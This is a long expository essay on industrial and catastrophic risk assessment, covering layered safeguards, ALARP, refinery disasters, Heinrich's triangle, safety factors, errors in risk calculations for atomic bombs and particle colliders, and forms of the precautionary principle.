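Refineries need flammable liquids, so their engineers have to rely on safeguards and decide how many are enough. Many use layer-of-protection analysis, a simplified form of probabilistic risk assessment that uses rough, power-of-ten estimates. They start with an event that could lead to an accident and multiply its yearly frequency by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed.

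Suppose a valve sticks open once in ten years and begins to overfill a tank. An operator should respond to an alarm, an automatic switch should stop the pump, and a drain should carry any overflow to a safe place. If each of these three layers fails one time in ten, the frequency of a dangerous spill is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year

or once in 10,000 years. That might meet the company's target, and none of the three layers has to be especially reliable.

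Now suppose that one shared cause, such as a power cut or years of poor maintenance, disables all three layers on 1% of the occasions when the plant needs them. On the other 99%, they fail independently as before. The frequency becomes

0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0011 a year

or about once in 900 years, which is 11 times as often. The shared cause now accounts for about nine-tenths of the danger, even though it is absent 99% of the time.

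An engineer might add a fourth layer that also fails one time in ten. This would cut the frequency by 90%, nearly back to once in 10,000 years, if the new layer is separate from the others, but by only about 8% if the same shared cause can disable it. Making the valve stick a tenth as often would also cut the frequency by 90%, regardless of how the layers fail.

The method therefore lets engineers count a safeguard only if it is independent of the other safeguards and of the event that starts the accident. An alarm that uses the same faulty gauge as the pump controls should not count. The rule works fairly well for shared wires and sensors but is much harder to apply to a shared maintenance budget. The Bhopal factory, for example, was losing money, and its managers had let several safeguards lapse before the night of the accident.

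In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, and the vapour exploded. The gauge that measured the fuel level had stuck, and a separate switch that should have stopped the filling failed because staff had not fitted the padlock that held it in its working position. Investigators found that the gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. That is about 50 times a year, or 500 times the frequency in the example above. Even perfectly independent layers would therefore have faced far more demands than an engineer using a typical figure would have assumed.

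### As low as reasonably practicable

A company can always add another layer of protection, but at some point the cost is far out of proportion to the added safety. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which safety engineers usually phrase as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

The test comes from a 1949 court case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The judges held that the mine's owner had to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could refuse a precaution only if that burden was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Employers must therefore take a precaution even if the burden slightly outweighs the benefit. They also have to prove that they could not reasonably have done more.

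HSE, the workplace-safety regulator, adds rough limits for the risk to any one person. It normally considers a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Below 1 in 1 million, it considers the risk broadly acceptable and does not usually press for more. Between these limits, the company has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate. (The frequency-consequence limits for large accidents come on top of this.)

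Take an imaginary wall that costs £200,000 and lasts 25 years. It would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The expected number of deaths it prevents is

10 × 0.00009 × 25 = 0.0225

If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the wall is worth £45,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. If "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, the company must spend up to £450,000, so it has to build the wall. If the phrase means three times the benefit, the limit is £135,000 and the company can refuse.

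HSE has not fixed the multiple. Its guidance cites evidence from the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which suggested a factor of three for workers and between two and ten for the public, rising with the level of risk. Leaving the multiple open gives inspectors room for judgement, but it means the result can depend on a number that nobody has properly justified. HSE limits the problem by expecting companies to follow established good practice first, so they cannot use a calculation to avoid fitting a standard safeguard.

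The European Commission thought the test was too lenient and took Britain to the European Court of Justice, arguing that employers should not be able to plead cost in this way. The court dismissed the case in 2007. ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis but much looser than a rule that considers only the worst outcome, because a tiny reduction in the chance of a disaster cannot justify unlimited spending. Its main weakness is that the company usually estimates its own risk. If it expects an accident once in 10,000 years when the true rate is once in 900, it will undervalue every safeguard against that accident by a factor of about 11.

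### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after maintenance. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid because an instrument showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid flowed into a drum with a vent that opened straight to the air, and the resulting cloud of vapour exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were in or near temporary office trailers that BP had put close to the unit. Moving the trailers farther away would probably have saved them without making the explosion less likely.

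The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, found that the refinery's injury rate in 2004 was the lowest in its history. At the board's urging, BP appointed a panel chaired by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine safety at its five American refineries. In January 2007 the Baker Panel reported that BP had worked hard on personal safety, such as preventing falls and vehicle accidents, with good results. But the panel found that BP had neglected process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, and had wrongly taken its falling injury rates as evidence that its processes were safe.

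The drum at Texas City had released flammable vapour in at least eight earlier incidents, two of which caused fires. None became a disaster, and BP did not connect the drum to a flare that would have burned the vapour safely. These releases were good reason to worry, and a better warning than the number of minor injuries such as sprained ankles, which was steadily falling.

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, gas escaped from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had leased from Transocean. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months. The crew had misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, then failed to close the well.

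Managers from both companies were on board that day, partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. Transocean later told shareholders that, by its usual statistical measures, 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history. The statement was accurate, since 11 deaths hardly change an injury rate across a large company, but the measures clearly left out something important.

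People remember these two companies because they had disasters. Other companies may have had low injury rates and no disasters, or high injury rates and explosions. The two cases therefore prove that a company with a good injury record can still have a major accident, but they cannot show whether companies with fewer injuries usually have fewer major accidents.

### Heinrich's triangle

Many safety managers believe that reducing minor accidents reduces serious ones in proportion. This belief comes from *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) by Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. People drew these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many managers concluded that they could prevent serious accidents by reducing the small ones at the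 bottom.

The idea is plausible for accidents of the same kind. A spanner that falls from a scaffold might miss everyone, bruise a shoulder or kill someone, depending mostly on luck. Tying tools to workers' belts would prevent all three outcomes. Heinrich's ratio was about similar accidents happening to the same person, though later users often forgot this. His original records have not survived, so nobody can check them.

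Some modern evidence supports Heinrich. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death later. Managers who ignored minor injuries there would have missed useful information. But most deaths at work happen one at a time, in accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, so the result is much weaker evidence about explosions that kill dozens of people.

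However, Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, found that large American airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended to have lower passenger death rates. Careful airlines may simply report more incidents, so a low count does not prove that an airline is safe.

National figures also fit the simple version of the triangle poorly. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate of non-fatal injuries and illnesses in private industry fell by about 36% between 2006 and 2018, while the rate of deaths at work fell by only about 17%. Employers may have become worse at reporting minor injuries, or may have prevented the kinds of accident that rarely kill.

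Adding different kinds of accident together can hide the danger of an explosion. Suppose a refinery records 290 slips and cuts and 10 small gas leaks in a year. If better gloves and boots halve the slips and cuts, the total falls by 48%, from 300 to 155, but an explosion is just as likely as before. Halving the leaks instead would reduce the total by less than 2%, but would probably do far more to prevent an explosion. After Texas City, the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published a standard for counting leaks and failures of safety equipment separately from injuries.

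The EPA defends its proposal to weaken the 2024 rule by citing a drop in accidents. According to agency figures reported in Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026), reportable accidents under the Risk Management Program fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The EPA takes this as evidence that the older requirements were working well enough. The Environmental Protection Network, which opposes the proposal, points out in *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that the main provisions of the 2024 rule had not taken effect by 2023. It also counts 335 accidents in the same period that affected people or property outside the plant.

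Data from before 2024 are the right data for judging the older requirements, so their timing does not prove the EPA wrong. They are counts of chemical accidents, which makes them more relevant to a large release than counts of slips and cuts would be. But a decade of counts, like a single plant's records, cannot show much about the rarest and worst accidents.

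## When the risk calculation itself may be wrong

A calculated accident probability, such as the workshop tank's 1 in 10,000 chance of a rupture, is correct only if the analyst thought of every way the system could fail, chose a suitable model and made no arithmetic errors. Engineers guarded against their own mistakes long before they calculated such probabilities, mostly by making things stronger than seemed necessary.

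### Safety factors

If a bridge should never have to carry more than 100 tonnes and its designers make it strong enough for 200, it has a safety factor of 2. Builders have added extra strength since ancient times, but numerical safety factors date only from the 19th century. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

According to Hansson, the extra strength covers five sources of failure: loads heavier than expected, materials weaker than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error, for instance in the design.

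Engineers can often describe how loads and materials vary with probability curves, but they know very little about the far ends of those curves. Suppose the heaviest load on a bridge each year averages 100 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 20. A statistician could reasonably fit either a lognormal or a gamma curve, two common shapes that extend further above the average than below it.

| Heaviest load in a year | Chance on a lognormal curve | Chance on a gamma curve |
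|---|---|---|
| Over 120 tonnes | 15% | 16% |
| Over 200 tonnes | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 29,000 |
| Over 250 tonnes | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 43 million |

A century of records would not be enough to tell which curve is right, because the curves hardly differ in the range the records cover. Yet the choice of curve changes the estimated chance of a 250-tonne load by a factor of about 50.

Engineers usually don't have a probability curve for wrong theories, unknown failures or human error. Hansson finds it hard to see how anyone could accurately adjust a calculation for the possibility that the same calculation is wrong. A safety factor avoids this problem because it does not depend on the cause of the mistake. A bridge built to hold 150 tonnes instead of the expected 100 can carry the extra 50 whether lorries became heavier or someone misplaced a digit when estimating the load.

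Modern building codes often split the factor in two. As Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe the method, engineers take a high estimate of the load, S, and a low estimate of the strength, R, and require

S × γ_S ≤ R / γ_R

where γ_S and γ_R are safety factors of at least 1. With a load of 100 tonnes and factors of 1.5 and 1.2, the structure needs a strength of at least 180 tonnes. Toxicologists do something similar when they have tested a chemical only on animals. If 50 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight has no visible ill effect on mice, they might divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than mice, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. That leaves 0.5 milligrams.

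The factors of ten are round numbers, and a chemical could be 50 times as toxic to people as to mice. Clausen and Cantwell argue that such factors still reflect real knowledge and a judgement about how much safety is enough. But they warn that people have kept some factors partly because the factors seem to work, and that this impression can be based on very little information.

### The unsinkable ship

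The *Titanic*'s hull had 16 compartments, and the ship could stay afloat with four of them flooded. Its owners believed it could not sink, so they provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board, and some 1,500 died.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A probabilistic risk assessment finds that the chance of the ship sinking is extremely low. A cost-benefit analysis then shows that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they are expected to save, and that the money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson asks whether the engineer should leave the lifeboats out.

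Hansson thinks a good engineer should keep the lifeboats, because the calculations may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. The cost-benefit analyst can answer that any calculation may be wrong, so the same reasoning would justify a second set of lifeboats, and a third. To reply, the engineer needs some idea of how likely the analysis is to be wrong and, if it is, how likely the ship is to sink.

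### Adding the chance of a mistake

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. When experts report the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. Then

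P(disaster) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6

or about 1 in a million, which is 1,000 times the reported figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance of a flaw, so if the experts improved their calculation from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion, it would hardly change.

The chance of a serious flaw in an expert's risk calculation may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill a patient.

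"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because physicists of his day did not know about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, understood the physics but left one reaction, involving lithium-7, out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one team's software used imperial units where another's expected metric ones.

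Ordinary error bars usually cover little of the chance that the risk calculation itself is wrong. Rasmussen's team put a factor of five on either side of its meltdown estimate, but even that range could not allow for an accident that nobody on the team had thought of.

The engineer can also apply the formula to the lifeboats. Suppose they cost $20 million and would save 2,000 people if the ship sank. The analyst's figure of $1 billion per life saved then implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of sinking. If the owner is willing to spend $10 million to save a life, the boats are worth buying once that chance reaches 1 in 1,000. A 1 in 50 chance that the analysis is flawed does not seem pessimistic for a new type of ship. If a flawed analysis means a 1 in 10 chance of sinking, the combined chance is 1 in 500, so the ship should have boats. A second set would save few extra people and would not be worth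 buying. But if the chance of a flaw and the chance of sinking given a flaw were each 1 in 1,000, even the first set would not be worth buying, so Hansson's advice depends on how far the analysis can be trusted.

The correction matters only when the calculated probability is very low. It might raise an estimate of 10% to just 10.001%. A probability of 1 in a billion can rise much further than it can fall, which answers the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well mean the danger is smaller than reported.

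Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might also be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is flawed and the report's estimate of 1 in a billion is correct, the combined estimate is about 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the reported figure.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it, the fire would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at the Los Alamos laboratory, estimated that the chance of this was very low. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that when the first bomb went off in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not call such a fire impossible.

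Compton's limit of three in a million is poorly sourced. It comes from an interview he gave to the novelist Pearl Buck, which *The American Weekly* published in March 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage in which Buck writes that Compton would have stopped if the chance had been "more than approximately three in one million", and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less".

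No calculation behind Compton's figure is known. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the main technical report, which Teller and two colleagues wrote in 1946, contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. In 2000 Kent, a physicist, asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, misquotes the figure as one in three million, a ninth of what Compton gave.

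Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, so Kent infers that Compton probably did say something like what it reported. If so, the figure is fair evidence of the risk that Compton, at least, was willing to take with everyone's life, though it is poor evidence of what the physicists had calculated.

The physicists had concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite, so the remaining risk was that they were mistaken. They dealt with this partly by checking for a safety margin, as a bridge builder would. The 1946 report compares the energy that the burning air would lose with the energy it would gain, and calls the ratio a "safety factor". The losses were always greater, although the margin narrowed at very high temperatures. Teller and his colleagues still thought the argument so complex, and its experimental basis so thin, that further work was highly desirable.

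In the early 1950s the government built an accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to measure the reactions. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's group had assumed, so the real margin was wider. Bethe's public statements became firmer. Time reported him telling a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and in a letter published in 1976 he wrote that it was "simply impossible". He was almost certainly right in 1945 as well, but he had much less evidence then. The Castle Bravo test in 1954 showed that the same laboratory, Los Alamos, could overlook an important reaction.

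### Particle colliders

In 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), some people feared that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert everything they touched into more of the same, and so consume the Earth. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this could not happen. They also had evidence from a natural experiment, since the Moon has survived billions of years of violent collisions caused by cosmic rays.

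Dar and colleagues used similar evidence about stars to calculate that the chance of a catastrophe over RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called this limit "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied this limit by the world's six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Busza and colleagues said that limits as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the description and relied on the theoretical arguments.

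These figures are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero. He objects that physicists presented the limits as sufficient reassurance by themselves.

Dar's calculation also took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues note that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it was meant to rule out. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because no one would be around to notice if it had been destroyed.

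The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was that it might create a black hole. In a 2008 review, Giddings and Mangano argued that any such black hole should evaporate at once. If it did not, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that got stuck in the Earth without destroying it. If black holes could be both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would long ago have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

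Ord and colleagues praise this design because a later argument can hold if an earlier one fails. It applies defence in depth to reasoning and has the same weakness, since a mistake about basic physics could undermine several of the arguments at once.

The reviewers did not publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 at a conference. A number that small is of little use to people deciding whether to switch on the machine, because they have far more reason to worry about a mistake in the argument.

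Ord and colleagues then worked backwards from a limit on expected deaths. If 1,000 were acceptable (a number chosen only for illustration), the chance of destroying a world of 6.5 billion people would have to stay below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety review had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume the chance was that low without a substantial argument, and wanted more work done before anyone relied on the review alone. The LHC went ahead and the Earth has survived, but Tegmark and Bostrom's point applies to that evidence too, because nobody would be alive to observe the other outcome.

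### Choosing a number for the unknown

This calculation is weakest in its estimate of the probability of disaster if the analysis is flawed. If a physicist sets that probability at 1 in a billion instead of 0.15%, the LHC's expected death toll falls from about 1,000 to less than a thousandth of one death. The formula is correct with either number, so it provides no basis for choosing between them.

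Ord and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who claims the risk is low. This seems too strict when the only reason to expect a disaster is that nobody has rigorously disproved it. A bridge usually stands even if the proof of its safety is faulty. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the RHIC argument, their upper limit on the risk was 1 in a trillion a year, down from 2 in a billion, though the correction relied on further models that could also be wrong.

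On the Effective Altruism Forum, bgarfinkel observes that when a risk is hard to analyse, the evidence can move people only so far from their initial estimates. Someone who starts near 50% and someone who starts near zero may both read everything available and still disagree. He adds that it can be rational to worry more about a danger because it is hard to analyse, even if you expect that understanding it better would probably reassure you.

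One objection is that the argument could forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. A related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could block any action by claiming it has a tiny chance of causing a large enough harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this objection doesn't apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

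The pencil reply works less well for colliders, where someone has at least described how a disaster could happen. It also does not settle how low the risk has to be. Kent starts from British rules for nuclear waste, which allow at most a 1 in a million yearly chance of an event that might kill about five people. Scaled up to the whole population, the limit becomes about 10^-15 a year. No argument by fallible people could meet that limit on its own. If the argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 10^-12, which nobody could demonstrate. Kent concedes that the benefits of research might justify a looser limit. But he rejects a test that some collider officials discussed, under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction by an asteroid, because an existing danger does not justify adding another.

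Experts can make a flaw in the calculation less likely. Ord and colleagues suggest that independent groups repeat the calculation, and that one team try to show the danger is real while another tries to assess it neutrally. If the same method also predicts smaller, more common accidents, experts can check those predictions against the record, but they can't do this for a disaster that has no smaller version. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) makes such a check on nuclear power, where some claimed rates are as low as one failure per million reactor-years. The three severe accidents on record imply a rate about 200 times higher, though they happened in older designs.

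### What margins cost

Extra strength costs money and adds weight, which matters in anything that has to move. Aviation rules usually require a safety factor of only 1.5 for an aircraft's structure, lower than for many structures on the ground, and manufacturers compensate with careful testing and inspection. A fixed factor can also waste material on a well-understood part while leaving too little margin in a new one. Engineers who calculate probabilities can add strength where it prevents the most failures.

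Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that the two methods complement each other. Probabilistic assessment is useful for setting priorities and judging how much a particular measure helps, but in most applications the inputs are too uncertain for it to yield an objective probability of failure. Safety factors remain essential for dangers that have no meaningful probability. Möller and Hansson (2008) likewise find in *Principles of engineering safety* that important parts of safety practice make more sense as ways to cope with uncertainty as well as known risk.

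Sweden, for example, plans to seal its nuclear waste in copper canisters, pack clay around them and bury them deep in stable rock. Hansson says the plan has more barriers than the usual standards of probabilistic assessment require. The clay and rock are there in case the copper fails for a reason left out of the calculation.

This division of labour is sensible, but it gives designers no guidance on how large a margin should be when no probability is available, which is when they need it most.

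### Backups that cause accidents

A safety margin can also create a new danger. After the *Titanic* sank, American lawmakers demanded more lifeboats on passenger ships. The *Eastland*, a Great Lakes excursion ship, was already unstable when its owners added boats and rafts high on its decks in July 1915. About three weeks later it rolled over beside its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. George Hilton, who wrote a history of the disaster, blamed the added weight.

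The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and one event quickly leads to another, small failures will sooner or later combine in ways that nobody could foresee. Safety devices add parts, and so create more ways for failures to combine. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

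In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan described similar cases among American nuclear weapons. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if contact with the base was lost, the crew could check whether it had been attacked. In 1968 a bomber on that mission crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Sagan argued that if it had hit the base, commanders could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time and mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack.

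Adding backups can eventually stop reducing risk. Suppose a pump has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping in an emergency and a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding and wrecking any pumps beside it. Adding a second pump cuts the chance of losing all the water from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 3,300. A third makes almost no difference, because the extra chance of an explosion cancels the benefit, and a fourth raises the chance to 1 in 2,500. Sagan also warned that guards may pay less attention when they know that others are watching, and that operators may push a system harder because it has a backup.

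Perrow thought that some technologies, including nuclear power, were too dangerous to keep. Airliners are a good reason to doubt that complexity always outweighs the benefit of safeguards, since they have many backups and have become much safer. But his examples and Sagan's do show that a designer has to examine each safeguard as a possible cause of accidents. A thicker beam adds weight but few new interactions, while an automatic valve can open or close at the wrong moment.

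Leveson's objection goes further, because no amount of extra strength or backup equipment prevents an accident in which every part works as designed. In *Engineering a Safer World* she describes a chemical reactor run by a computer. The programmers had followed an instruction to make the computer leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm if anything in the plant went wrong. A gearbox ran low on oil just after the computer had added catalyst to the reactor and begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer kept the flow low while the operators looked into the alarm. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

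A second computer with the same instructions would have done the same thing. A larger relief valve might have saved the vessel, but the chemicals would still have escaped. To prevent the accident, someone would have had to ask beforehand whether leaving the controls alone would ever be dangerous.

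## The precautionary principle and other rules for deciding without probabilities

Safety margins help engineers once someone has decided to build a bridge or a chemical plant. Governments often have to decide earlier whether to allow a new chemical or technology at all, when nobody knows how likely it is to do harm. Many of them appeal to the precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the principle's supporters are partly reacting to cases such as asbestos, in which regulators waited for proof until it was too late to prevent severe damage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the principle obliges states to regulate AI.

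### Weak and strong forms

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments that face "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on a stronger form of the precautionary principle at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established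 scientifically". It also places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent rather than the public.

The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that all such rules have three parts. The damage condition describes the harm, the knowledge condition sets how much evidence of that harm is needed, and the remedy is the action to take when a case meets both conditions.

| | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
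|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | There is a threat, but no full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | There is a threat, but science has not fully established cause and effect | Take precautions, and make the proponent bear the burden of proof |

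The Rio wording stops governments from using a lack of complete certainty as an excuse for delay, but they can still refuse a measure because it costs too much. Critics call this trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. The philosopher Steel tries to answer them in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, partly with a historical argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he argues that regulators have repeatedly waited too long, while many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved no regulation or only mild steps, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. If he is right, the excuse is worth forbidding. But the record is weaker evidence for a strong rule, because officials never had to follow one, so the record can't include the mistakes it might cause.

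Nobody could meet the Wingspread burden of proof if it meant proving that a product is harmless. Suppose 10% of people die of heart attacks, and a chemical raises that to 11% among those exposed. The chemical kills one in 100 of them, yet even a large study could easily miss the difference. Defenders reply that a company only has to show safety to a set standard, and that having to do so gives it a reason to investigate its own products. That is reasonable, but people then have to agree on how high the standard should be.

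Economists have a reason to worry about irreversible damage in particular, and it does not depend on any special fear of bad outcomes. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it is worth paying to keep an option open if you expect to learn more later. Suppose a forest is worth $10 million as timber. There is a 1 in 4 chance that research over the next year will show it to be worth $30 million standing, and otherwise it is worth nothing standing. If the owner had to decide for good today, she should log it, because $10 million is more than a quarter of $30 million. But if waiting a year costs her only $1 million of the timber's value, waiting is worth

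0.25 × $30 million + 0.75 × $9 million = $14.25 million

so she should wait. The same reasoning can support acting early. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so a government that waits to learn more about the climate is also doing something it cannot undo.

### Three rules and a dying lake

Neither form of the principle settles how to choose when every option could turn out badly. Hansson gives the example of a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Officials can add iron acetate to it or do nothing, and scientists hold three opinions about what would happen. Losing the lake counts as −12, and the harm the iron would do to animals that drink the water counts as −5.

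| | Iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, the officials compare the worst outcomes and do nothing, because −12 is better than −17.

Under minimax regret, they pick the choice with the smallest possible maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best one they could have made. If iron would have saved the lake, doing nothing gives −12 when they could have had −5, a regret of 7. Adding iron never leads to a regret above 5, so they add it.

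To use expected value, the officials need probabilities. If the three opinions are equally likely, adding iron has an expected value of −9 and doing nothing −8, so they do nothing. The iron costs 5 whichever opinion is right, but it prevents a loss of 12 only if the first opinion is right. If p is the probability of that opinion, adding iron is worth it when 12p > 5, which means p must be above about 42%. The officials don't need to know how likely the other two opinions are.

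Economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a version of the precautionary principle because it gives some weight to benefits people miss out on. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. He also points out that maximin only requires people to rank the outcomes, while minimax regret requires them to give the outcomes numerical values. Either choice can be described as cautious, since adding the iron protects the lake and leaving it out protects the animals. Steel argues that a principle meant to guide policy can't be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

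Another defect of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the answer. Suppose an engineer proposes draining and refilling the lake, which would be worth −5 if the third opinion is right and −30 otherwise. This is a terrible idea, with a possible regret of 30. But it raises the largest regret of adding iron from 5 to 12, because if the lake was going to die anyway, draining it would have been much better than adding iron. The largest regret of doing nothing stays at 7, so under this rule the officials should now do nothing.

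### Harsanyi's objection and Gardiner's reply

The economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin in 1975, in a critique of the philosopher John Rawls. He imagined someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago. She would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin she should stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi added that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street. He thought people should estimate probabilities as well as they can and maximise expected utility.

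His example is slightly unfair, because a taxi could also kill her in New York. If the worst outcome of both jobs is an early death, maximin doesn't favor either one. This is still a problem for the rule, since almost any two options have a fatal worst case if someone describes them in enough detail.

Stephen Gardiner defends a restricted version in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Borrowing from Rawls, he would apply maximin only if

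- nobody has reliable probabilities,
- the people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees,
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes, and
- those outcomes are realistic.

Harsanyi's traveller fails the first two conditions, because airlines' crash rates are well known and she cares a great deal about the better job. The lake case probably fails too, because doing nothing guarantees only that the outcome will be no worse than losing the lake. If that loss is unacceptable, there is no safe minimum.

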